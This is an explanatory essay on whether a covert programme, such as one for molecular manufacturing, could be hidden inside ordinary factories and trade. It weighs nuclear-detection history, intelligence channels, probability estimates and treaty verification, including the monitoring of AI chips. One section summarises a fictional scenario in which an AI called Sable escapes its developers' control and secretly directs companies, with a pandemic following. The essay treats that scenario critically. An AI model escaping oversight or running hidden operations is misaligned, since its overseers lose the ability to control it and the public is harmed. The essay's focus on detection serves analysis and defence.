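# Could a dangerous new technology be hidden from governments in ordinary factories and imports?

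## What would have to be hidden, and how governments look for it

In a covert industrial programme, a state, a company or a smaller group builds a dangerous capability while passing the work off as something ordinary. The best-known cases are secret nuclear weapons programmes, though states have also hidden chemical and biological weapons work behind civilian industry. Intelligence agencies have hunted for such programmes since the 1940s, and international inspectors joined them later. The question is whether a new and dangerous way of making things could escape detection if its builders kept it inside normal manufacturing and trade.

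A hidden programme might occupy one part of a plant on an industrial estate, where staff make something that a foreign government would go to great lengths to stop. The plant has a plausible product, a car park and a loading bay. The company that owns it belongs to a second company in another country, and no public document names the person who ultimately controls both. The plant buys machine tools, electronics and common chemicals, as thousands of other firms do.

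A hidden plant needs a cover, an innocent explanation for the activity that outsiders can see. The cover is easier to maintain when the plant buys dual-use goods, which have both ordinary civilian uses and dangerous ones. Signatures, the observable traces of an activity, can expose the plant despite its cover. They include heat, emissions, power use, purchases and the movement of specialists.

Atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular manufacturing, raises the question most sharply. It would build products by placing molecules exactly. Eric Drexler, the engineer most associated with the idea, envisages "nanofactories" of desktop size or larger that would assemble objects from data files, somewhat as a 3D printer does, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. The technology is still only a proposal, and in 2015 the charity evaluator GiveWell found no scientific consensus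 that it was possible even in principle. But GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also explains why people worry about concealment: working nanofactories would probably let their owners produce new weapons quickly and cheaply from a very small manufacturing base, and could make more nanofactories. A base that small would need few workers and few purchases. The specialists GiveWell interviewed thought it extremely unlikely that a close observer of the field would be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capability, unless someone ran a secret "Manhattan Project", and they disagreed about how plausible that was.

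### Hidden in what sense, and from whom

A programme can be hidden in several ways. A government may not know that it exists. It may know about the plant but misunderstand its purpose, or know the purpose but misjudge the progress, expecting a result in ten years when it will take three. It may even know exactly what a factory makes but not who owns it. The builders do not need to keep all of this secret, since a plant can stand in full view of the road if nobody suspects what it is for.

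Hiding a programme from newspapers and neighbours is far easier than hiding it from a well-funded foreign intelligence service, which can discover it years before the public does. Thomas Saether, a Norwegian security analyst, notes in The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* that an agency that has found a secret site often prefers to keep quiet, because disclosure could prompt the other state to defend the site or build another. The date the public learned of a programme is therefore a poor guide to when a rival government did.

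A programme also has to stay hidden for as long as the work takes, and twenty years of secrecy is harder to achieve than six months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear activity, groups the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material according to how long they would take: two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. Its inspectors check the shorter routes more often and more intensively, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

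### Where the information comes from

*What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists six types of intelligence collection: signals, imagery, measurement and signature, human, open-source and geospatial. Trade records and inspections are also useful for finding a hidden factory.

People are the oldest source of intelligence and often the best. In the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a committee of American scientists judged human intelligence (information from spies, defectors and whistleblowers) the surest way to locate a secret store of weapons. They expected it to work even better against secret production, which takes more people. South Africa's weapons programme, which built six bombs, reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life and never more than 300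 at once, with thousands more in uranium work that was not secret. The committee thought that even an experienced state would need several hundred people, and that a single leak or defection could be enough to expose the programme. A person can also explain what a building is for, which a camera cannot. But managers can divide the work so that few employees understand it, and it is hard to recruit informants in closed societies. Human intelligence also depends heavily on the number of people involved, and a programme that needed 30 people instead of 300 would give a foreign service a tenth as many potential informants.

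Intercepted communications can link people who have no innocent reason to be in touch, or reveal an attempt to import a controlled material. The committee valued them mainly for helping analysts decide which of many facilities to examine more closely. They yield little when the few people involved have little to discuss, and an intercepted order for ordinary parts looks like any other order.

Commercial satellite images have improved a great deal and now show details of about 30 centimetres, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023). The satellites also return to the same place often enough for analysts to follow construction and traffic over time. Small satellites have added to the supply of images. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on technology and arms control, counted nearly 1,000 working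 nanosatellites in April of that year. Analysts can use satellite images to find large or oddly shaped sites, such as uranium mines and reactors, but cannot see inside a warehouse. Saether compares searching without a lead to looking for a needle in a haystack without knowing whether there is a needle.

Trade and financial records show who bought what, from whom and with whose money. They are most useful when a programme needs something rare from abroad. Dual-use goods make the records harder to interpret, as do front companies, which pose as ordinary businesses while acting for someone else. Goods bought at home may never pass through customs. Even complete records leave some uncertainty. After South Africa gave up its bombs, it opened its production records to the IAEA, whose inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output over its whole history. They could account for the highly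 enriched uranium to within about 25 kilograms, or roughly 5 percent of the declared stock. That is about the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first weapon, and the uncertainty was this large even though the programme was small and its owners were cooperating.

Open sources include scientific papers, company filings, news reports and commercial imagery. The National Academies treat them as a way to decide where secret intelligence systems should look and to corroborate what those systems find. They are also useful politically, because a government can publish a commercial image without revealing what its own satellites can do. However, their quality is uneven, and people running a careful secret programme publish nothing about it.

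Inspection is the only method in which an outsider enters the building with permission. The IAEA checks civilian nuclear activity through safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting, under which it carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites in 2024. But inspectors mostly go to sites that states have declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of how well such systems have worked, found that the IAEA's standard agreements repeatedly failed to reveal undeclared facilities, especially before the 1990s, although the weapons programmes behind them all came to light or ended before producing a bomb.

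An additional protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By mid-2025, one was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards. But Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, among the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the IAEA could vouch for all nuclear material in only 75 for 2024. In 61 others, it could vouch only for the material that the state had declared. The IAEA can also lose access altogether, as it did in Iran, where it stopped all field verification in February (IAEA, 2026). A factory that used no nuclear material would be outside the agency's remit.

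### Physical traces: the nuclear example

The remaining source of evidence is environmental traces, which scientists have studied most closely for nuclear work. Scott Kemp, a professor of nuclear science at MIT, went through the stages of a weapons programme for MIT News' *Explained* in 2018, and the traces he described get fainter as the work gets closer to a bomb.

Plutonium is the easier of the two weapons materials to detect because it comes from reactors, which produce a lot of heat. Infrared satellites can search for that heat as it leaves a building or enters a river. Reactors and the chemical plants that process their fuel also leak small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton, which governments already monitor. A state could suppress these gases with some effort, so Kemp would not promise that detectors would find them.

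Uranium enrichment gives off fainter signs. A gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactor fuel or weapons, uses a uranium gas that occasionally escapes. In moist air, the gas breaks down into an acid, which disappears almost at once, and a fine dust whose chemical form is unique to uranium processing, though the trace it leaves is very faint. According to the National Research Council's figures, a reactor making enough plutonium for about ten weapons a year gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, while a centrifuge plant of similar output draws about 300 kilowatts, roughly 800 times less. In power use and floor area, the centrifuge plant resembles many large commercial buildings.

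Kemp said that the last stage, putting the device together, could take place in an office building and would be nearly impossible to detect. International efforts therefore concentrate on the production of the material.

Environmental sampling is better at confirming suspicions about a known site than at finding a secret plant. The National Research Council describes a 1999 IAEA study that modelled 26 air-sampling stations spread over a million square kilometres of the Middle East. Within the areas that had the roads, power lines and towns a secret plant would need, the stations could reliably detect krypton from a small plutonium-separation plant across 85 percent of the ground. For a centrifuge plant, the figure was 2 percent, even on generous assumptions about leaks. Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust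 system of this kind, and attributed this to cost, weak detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals. Two years later he proposed cheap solar-powered boxes to detect uranium dust, which he hoped future engineering would make possible. Analysts could then use weather data to trace the dust back to a few city blocks. Sampling already works well at sites under suspicion, where inspectors can wipe a surface and analyse the particles.

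Kemp said that the most powerful insights into Iran's programme had come from traditional intelligence, not inspections. Such intelligence has a chance of working because so many people are involved. But he called it unreliable in places like North Korea and wanted technical detection as a second layer.

All of this concerns nuclear technology, whose signatures scientists have catalogued for decades. The National Academies warned in 2023 that current detection methods were developed around traditional reactors, centrifuge plants and fuel reprocessing, and that newer nuclear techniques still need their own. Atomically precise manufacturing has no working plant that scientists could study to learn what its signature would be.

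### Noticing, recognising and acting in time

Saether separates three tasks for a government that intends to destroy a secret nuclear site: detecting it, characterising it and neutralising it. Stopping any covert programme involves similar steps. Someone must notice a trace, such as a new building or an odd order. Analysts must then recognise what the trace belongs to. Finally, the government must act before the capability is usable, through diplomacy, sanctions, sabotage or force. An agency can have photographs of a site for years without recognising what they show.

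Two terms follow from this. Detection lag is the time between the start of a secret programme and the moment a foreign government recognises it. Timely detection is recognition early enough for a government to act before the capability is usable. If *T* is the time from the start of the programme to a usable capability, *L* the detection lag and *R* the time a government needs to respond, then detection is timely when

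*L* + *R* < *T*.

Suppose a programme takes ten years and governments need two years to respond. Detecting it after seven years is soon enough, even if the delay looks embarrassing afterwards. If the programme takes only four years, detecting it after three leaves too little time to respond.

The IAEA has built the same idea into its rules. Its formal objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) bases the required speed on conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimates run from about a week to a year, depending on the material. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the nuclear analyst Thomas Cochran objected that this leaves out *R*. He argued that for the most sensitive material, detection within the IAEA's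 one-month target could still come too late, because a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council.

Atomically precise manufacturing would make the problem much worse if Drexler's projections held. He has proposed a production system that could double its own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would then take little more than a day. That is too fast for governments to respond, so they would have to detect the programme during the years of research, while it still consisted of specialists, instruments and money.

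There are three views on whether a covert programme would stay hidden. The first is that it could, because it would leave only faint traces, buy ordinary goods and mask its ownership, so a foreign intelligence service would have no lead to follow. The second is that it would be found, because serious work takes so many people and so much time that somebody would talk or some trace would expose it. The third is that intelligence agencies would see the signs but misread them, accepting the cover story or misjudging the programme's purpose or pace until it was too late to act.

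## The view that a covert programme could stay hidden

The argument that a dangerous programme could stay hidden has five premises: the capability can be small, it needs only ordinary goods, its makers need few outside experts, intelligence agencies cannot inspect every plant, and nobody knows what signs would reveal a technology that has never been built.

This argument is about what could happen, so someone could accept every premise and still expect most secret programmes to fail through bad luck or a talkative employee. But a high failure rate would not be very reassuring if one undiscovered plant were enough to do serious harm.

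No one can test the premises on a nanofactory, because none exists. The gas centrifuge is the best substitute. It was once a new industrial technology, it allowed an enormous task to be done in a large room, and by 1960 American officials were asking whether another country could hide one.

### What the centrifuge changed

Scott Kemp, whose account of nuclear traces came up earlier, has made the strongest historical case that a covert programme could stay hidden. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his description of the American plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by an older method called gaseous diffusion. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and had forty-four acres under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge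 plant that would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. In his account, the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary industry improved while the requirements for a bomb stayed the same. The paper draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen national programmes, including those of Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

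Accounts of his count differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he examined 21 programmes and found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Both figures come to about two thirds.

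Kemp also thinks that centrifuges make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect, since they use so little power and leak so little gas. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) had reported in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that a typical plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, too little for infrared imaging to pick out, whereas the older diffusion plants used 10,000. Instruments more than a few kilometres away cannot detect the leaking gas.

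Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, credits heat with the probable discovery of a North Korean enrichment site at Kangson. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that heat is useless, unless heat is more useful for checking a suspected building than for finding one.

American officials had worried about small centrifuge plants long before Kemp did. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) include a 1960 report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme. Union Carbide's analysts concluded that a building of "modest dimensions" could house a small plant, which would be "difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country". The commission's own staff judged that reactors were harder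 to hide than centrifuges and needed more labour and special equipment.

The premise about size is well supported, at least for this technology. But Kemp's twenty countries are better evidence about whether a country can build centrifuges than about whether it can hide them. West Germany and the Netherlands developed centrifuges openly, to make reactor fuel. Italy and Sweden developed them and never made weapons. Engineers in an open programme can advertise jobs, order parts by name and ask a colleague abroad when something breaks. A secret programme has to do the same work without those freedoms, and probably more slowly.

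Kemp argues that most states did not want the bomb, which would explain why so few have it even if small plants are easy to build and hide. They value their ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and many seem satisfied with knowing that they could build a bomb if they had to. If he is right, we can infer little from the small number of nuclear powers about how well governments can detect a secret programme, because few states have attempted one.

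### Ordinary goods and scarce skills

The premise about ordinary goods is weaker. A country may be able to build centrifuges from uncontrolled goods, but it still needs uranium, which is not an ordinary purchase. The commission's staff recognised this in 1960 and recommended controls on the uranium trade as well as safeguards on exported centrifuges. A programme built on carbon and common chemicals would need no comparable material that governments could control, which is one reason atomically precise manufacturing worries people more.

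The premise about outside experts has drawn the most serious replies. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that plans and equipment are easy to transfer, but tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, is not. A buyer may receive a complete machine and still not know why its designers chose one material over another or how to diagnose a failure.

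Montgomery's main case is A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who copied centrifuge plans while working for the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed their own simpler machines took two years on average. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His customers all relied on the same parts, so a government that learned to recognise those parts in one place could look for them in another. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya.

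Montgomery concludes that Khan's help slowed his clients down and exposed them. This is a good reason to doubt that a black market makes secret programmes easy, but it is a weaker reply to Kemp, who writes about countries whose own engineers could do the work without such help.

A single person can also bring the skill into a country. In the late 1950s the American government brought over Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on Soviet centrifuges as a prisoner after the war, to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. Union Carbide then assigned a team of no more than 15 people to build on the Soviet design. Within 15 months they could make every component themselves and had a small group of machines running together. Carrigan (2008), in *Constraining potential bomb builders*, argues that a determined state will find the knowledge it needs, tacit or written, and therefore proposes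 that governments track where such knowledge goes instead of hoping to stop it.

Organisation may be a bigger obstacle than skill. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts seventeen dedicated nuclear weapons projects. The first seven all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the next ten had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about seventeen years. Later projects should have been faster if technology were the main difficulty, and Hymans blames management instead. Most of the later projects belonged to states whose leaders could overrule scientists, reward flattery and set teams against each other. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium.

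Kemp accepts part of this. He says a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. But he and Hymans disagree about how common the problem is.

Poor management slows a programme, which gives other governments more time to find it, but it does not make the programme more visible. Hymans himself points out that Western intelligence services and the IAEA knew nothing of Iraq's huge project until the end of the first Gulf War. His explanation also applies to badly governed states, and a well-run company or a state with a professional civil service would be more like the seven early successes.

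In 1960, Union Carbide's analysts thought an advanced industrial country would need about five years to begin producing weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges. By 1964 they had raised the estimate to eight years, or five if the country knew something of American progress. They expected the least industrialised countries to need foreign advisers and imported equipment, and to have trouble keeping the plant completely secret.

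### Too many buildings, and a signature nobody has seen

No agency can inspect every factory, and even a good remote test would struggle with the numbers. Suppose that a country has 100,000 industrial buildings of a suitable size, one of which hides a secret plant. A sensor recognises such a plant nine times in ten and wrongly flags one innocent building in a hundred. Used on every building, it would flag about 1,000 innocent ones. The chance that any particular flagged building is the right one would be

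0.9 / (0.9 + 1,000),

or less than one in a thousand. Analysts would have to investigate a thousand bakeries and machine shops, and might still miss the plant.

If an informant narrowed the search to 50 buildings, the same sensor would produce, on average, about one false alarm in every two searches, and a flagged building would be the right one about 65 percent of the time. The premise is true, but agencies do not search at random, so the number of factories protects a hidden programme only as long as nobody supplies a lead.

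A government that doesn't know a new technology's signature can partly solve the problem by building the technology itself. The American commission did roughly this with the centrifuge. It paid for Union Carbide's small set of machines to find out how the technology would affect the economics of enrichment and the spread of weapons, and had no plan for a pilot plant. But the commission knew what to build only because it had found Zippe. The Americans also learned that a centrifuge plant would be hard to detect because its signature was faint, so knowing the signature was of limited use.

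Any programme, however new its physics, leaves traces like those of an ordinary business because it pays salaries, takes deliveries and uses electricity. People can notice these traces without having seen the technology before, but a cover story also explains these traces most easily.

### Nanotechnology and the fear of driving work underground

Writers on nanotechnology came to the idea of a hidden programme while arguing about bans. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* that humanity give up some lines of research, including molecular nanotechnology, because they were too dangerous. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up broad areas of technology would push them underground, where work would continue without ethics or regulation. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, similarly argued that harsh restrictions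 could create a black market in nanotechnology products, and that small nanofactories would be easy to smuggle.

The reasoning is plausible. A ban would end open publication, which is one of the easier ways to learn who is working on what. Responsible researchers would probably leave the field first, and the people who stayed would have the most to hide. But the writers were arguing against a ban, and they had no example of a banned nanotechnology laboratory. A ban would also make covert work harder to explain, since a company could no longer say that its molecular assembly work was for making better solar panels.

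Secrecy can attract attention too. When American officials wanted West Germany to classify its centrifuge research in 1960, the State Department's Philip Farley expected the Germans to resist, because their neighbours might suspect a weapons programme. That risk applies mainly to work that starts in the open, since outsiders would not notice a change if a project had been secret from the start.

### An AI behind the companies

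Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put an AI in charge of the hidden programme in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable in the near future and assigns it a large set of mathematical problems. Sable escapes its developers' control and works through companies and laboratories. A global pandemic follows in several waves, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's comparison of the book with its own video retelling.

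In an ordinary secret programme, the people who understand the project best are also best placed to betray it. The story changes this premise, because if an AI holds the plan, its human employees may understand only their own tasks. A foreign intelligence service that recruited a technician who prepares samples for a client would learn very little, because she would not know what the samples were for. The AI would still need premises, suppliers and bank accounts. It would also need staff unless automation could replace them.

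The story is weak evidence that any of this would work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. The part of the book containing the story is titled "One Extinction Scenario", which describes it fairly. Fiction can show that a series of steps fits together, but not how often the steps would go wrong, because the author decides what happens, including whether a customs officer becomes curious.

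### The objection from long experimentation

The main objection to the nanotechnology version is that the technology may not be feasible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that no machine could position atoms one by one with the control that molecular assemblers would need. Drexler replied that his proposals did not require such a machine, and pointed to the molecular machinery in living cells. No working device came out of the dispute, and GiveWell reported in 2015 that there was no scientific consensus, so it would be unwise to base much of the argument on the technology.

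Even if such a technology is possible, developing it could take years of trial and error, with instruments, failed prototypes and a growing number of specialists. Scientists proposed separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919, but their experiments failed for more than a decade before the first success, with chlorine, in 1934. The Manhattan Project tried the method on uranium and gave it up because the machines kept breaking down. A simple and reliable design emerged only from Soviet work after the war. Zippe demonstrated it in Virginia about forty years after the original proposal, and Union Carbide's 15 people then needed 15 months.

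The view that a programme could stay hidden is therefore much more plausible for someone copying a technology than for someone inventing it, because a copier can skip most of the long period of failure that an inventor has to get through. A very capable AI might shorten that period by choosing its experiments better, but it would still have to do some of them. For example, the wartime centrifuge failed as a working machine even though physicists had long understood the principle.

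Even long experimentation can be hidden, however. Part of the early Soviet centrifuge work took place in the late 1940s at an institute in a former sanatorium on the Black Sea. One of the American government's earliest sources on it may have been a returned German prisoner, whose account appears in a 1955 CIA report. He had seen little progress and passed on a colleague's opinion that the centrifuge would never work on an industrial scale. The Soviet Union, a closed state, had kept years of trial and error largely hidden, and the people who eventually described the work were men it had released.

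Defenders of the view can also make their case without nanotechnology. Centrifuges exist, and the disaster in the Sable story is a pandemic, which requires no nanofactory. The argument can use any capability that is small, dangerous and easy to mistake for ordinary work. But its premises must hold for each substitute, and they hold less well for real technologies than for the imagined nanofactory. No centrifuge plant can double its own capacity in three hours, so a government that discovers one after it starts running may still have time to act. A centrifuge plant also needs uranium, and even Kemp's cafeteria-sized plant took a few dozen technicians to build, any of whom could have talked.

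## The view that a covert programme would be found

People who expect governments to find a covert programme argue that a serious one would be hard to hide because it needs skilled staff, money, electricity, equipment and several years. Staff can talk, payments and purchases leave records, and electricity use produces heat that can be detected. Hiding one of these signs may not hide the others. A false product description can get a crate past a customs officer, but it doesn't stop an engineer from talking or hide the building's heat. The builders also have to evade every method of detection in every year, because a foreign government only has to find the programme once.

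### Many small chances

Suppose that informants, intercepted communications, trade and financial records, and satellite images each have a 10 percent chance of revealing the programme in a given year. Suppose also that these four channels are independent, so that the failure of one tells us nothing about the others. The programme then escapes all four in a year with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, which leaves a 34 percent chance of discovery. Over five years it has to escape twenty times, and the chance of discovery is

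1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

None of the four methods is much good alone, yet the programme has only about one chance in eight of lasting five years undiscovered.

Nobody has measured these chances, so the percentages are only illustrative. Seeing how the answer changes with the assumptions is more useful.

| Yearly chance of discovery through each channel | Found within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
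|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all four | 34% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% for all four | 19% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% for one, 1% for the other three | 13% | 49% | 74% |
| 1% for all four | 4% | 18% | 33% |

If good cover cuts the yearly chance of detection through each channel to 1 percent, the chance of detection over five years drops from 88 percent to 18. But builders who suppress three channels and neglect the fourth still have a roughly even chance of being found in that time. Optimists about detection are counting on builders to leave such a gap.

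A government also has to find the programme early enough to respond. If a response takes two years, the government has eight years to find a ten-year programme. With four independent channels, each with a 10 percent chance of detecting the programme in a given year, it will find it in time about 97 percent of the time. It has only two years to find a four-year programme, which lowers the chance to about 57 percent.

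### Whether the channels fail together

The calculation treats the channels as separate. Much of the dispute over whether a programme would be found is about this assumption, because one decision by the builders can weaken several channels at once. A small site needs fewer workers and fewer purchases, and gives off less heat. A plausible civilian product explains the purchases, the new recruits and the lorries.

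AI data centres are one example. Analysts measure their size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on ordinary commercial buildings. Satellites, aircraft and electricity records all depend on a site's power use and heat, so they all become less effective as it shrinks, and below a certain size using all three is little better than using one. Informants don't depend on power or heat, but a smaller site has fewer of them too.

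AI could cause several technical means of detection to fail at once. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap while flooding the information environment with noise and disinformation. The article concludes that human sources will matter more, but warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where a foreign service's officers will operate.

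Assuming that channels are independent can overstate the chance of discovery, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an outsider thinks a programme is equally likely to have poor cover, with a 10 percent chance of discovery through each channel every year, or good cover, with a 1 percent chance. The chance of discovery within five years is the average of 88 and 18 percent, or 53 percent. An analyst who first averaged the yearly chances for each channel to 5.5 percent and then assumed independence would get 68 percent. The gap widens with time because badly covered programmes tend to be found early. If a programme exists and has gone undiscovered for five years, the probability that its cover is good is about 87 percent, and the chance of finding it in the following year is about 8 percent, down from 19 percent in the first year.

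Dependence can also help the searchers. Analysts may learn from an intercepted call which building to photograph, and from the photograph whom to try to recruit. Four hints, each too faint to act on, might be convincing together. The simple calculation leaves this out, so it understates the odds that an agency that pools its information well will find a programme, provided it gets a first hint.

### Large projects and slow progress

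The case for discovery is easiest to make for very large projects. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that staff at Los Alamos lived on site, cut off from the outside world. The National Research Council notes that the Soviet Union still learned the project's general outlines and many technical details from people connected with it. One forum writer concludes that an actively secret project of that size is now probably impossible. The public might not hear of it for some time, but interested states almost certainly would before long.

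Another contributor to the same discussion asked what would happen if the builders kept the project small and slow. The table suggests they would gain little. Halving each yearly chance of discovery to 5 percent and doubling the time to ten years gives an overall chance of 87 percent, compared with 88 percent before. Going small lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the work, for instance because the site becomes too small for satellites to pick out. The longer schedule would also give rivals more time to reach the same technology first.

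Gradual progress is another reason to expect warning. In the Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories*, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall replied to a prediction that the first nanofactories would copy themselves and spread at a near-exponential rate. Hall expected the first ones to be expensive, unreliable machines that needed thousands of steps by skilled scientists to make a single new gadget, and that would probably break down before they could copy themselves. He compared owning one to owning ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1946, with decades of development still to come. He thought the governments of the major powers would probably develop the technology fastest. They already watch for anyone trying to get ahead of them with advanced technology, and their own nanotechnology would make that easier.

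If Hall is right that a programme would take decades, even a well-hidden one would probably be found. Four channels, each with a 1 percent chance per year of exposing it, would together have about a 70 percent chance of doing so within thirty years. A government that had built the early generations of the technology itself would also know roughly what signature to look for.

Hall's argument is weaker when applied to the major powers. He wrote that they would have no real reason to upset the existing order, but that is about their motives, not whether anyone would catch them. He also expected fairly capable AI to speed up product design by the time nanofactories worked, which would shorten the later generations. Gradual progress in the open helps a secret team as well as its pursuers, because the team can copy published work and hide only the last few steps.

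Another forum writer, replying to Yudkowsky, expects nanotechnology to arrive incrementally and spread across society, with defences developing alongside the threats. He may be right, but a society can have years of warning about a technology and still not know that someone is misusing it in a particular building.

### The official estimate for nuclear weapons

*Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2005 study, assesses how much a state could hide. It treats hidden stocks separately from new production and expresses much more confidence about detecting new production.

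The stock estimates come from accounting. Inspectors can compare a country's declared material with its production records, but the committee expected an error of at least 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium. If a country has 100 tons and the inspectors' uncertainty is 2 tons either way, hiding 0.4 tons would escape statistical detection 94 percent of the time, but the chance of escape falls sharply for larger amounts. The committee therefore treated about a fifth of the uncertainty as safe to hide. It judged that Russia and the United States could each conceal material for several hundred weapons, Britain, France and China enough for one or two dozen, and Israel, India and Pakistan enough for one or two at most. These figures consider only detection through accounting, and an informant could still reveal the hidden material.

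The committee gave no figure for new production, but it thought that hiding plutonium production was practically impossible. Even a centrifuge plant making enough uranium for about ten weapons a year would need around 10,000 machines and 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium annually, and mining or importing that uranium could reveal the programme. Overall, the committee judged that a clandestine weapons programme "very likely would not escape early detection".

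The committee drew partly on the history of American intelligence, which had learned of foreign weapons efforts relatively early "in every known case". That record leaves out any programme that was never discovered, a difficulty known as the selection problem. The committee's list of early detections also includes Iraq, which Hymans treats as a failure of Western intelligence.

In its conclusions, the committee limited this judgement to a complete, self-contained production programme in a state that was cooperating with a system of detailed declarations, and it predicted discovery "over time". The committee thought it much more likely that a state could assemble new weapons unnoticed if it already had a hidden stock of material.

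### What a treaty adds

Without a treaty, intelligence agencies have to work from outside, against a state that has promised nothing. Under a treaty with declarations and inspections, inspectors can enter a suspect building and take samples. The declarations also make the evidence easier to interpret. If a state must declare all its nuclear material, a single undeclared container is a violation unless the state can promptly explain it, so analysts don't have to prove what the container is for.

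Inspections could greatly raise the odds of detection. If four channels each have a 1 percent yearly chance of finding the programme, adding inspectors with a 20 percent yearly chance raises the five-year figure from 18 percent to 73. That is too high, because inspectors looking for undeclared sites usually need a lead, which has to come from the channels that good cover has already suppressed. The host government can also refuse inspections. The committee expected other governments to regard a refusal as an admission of guilt, but inspectors would still not get in, and Iran's halt to IAEA verification shows that a state may accept the suspicion.

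Governments may also be reluctant to use the powers they have. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, which that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one.

### Catching a covert superintelligence project

The most detailed recent argument that governments could catch a covert project comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote the Sable story. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Governments would locate AI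 chips through supply records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they accept that the political will does not exist.

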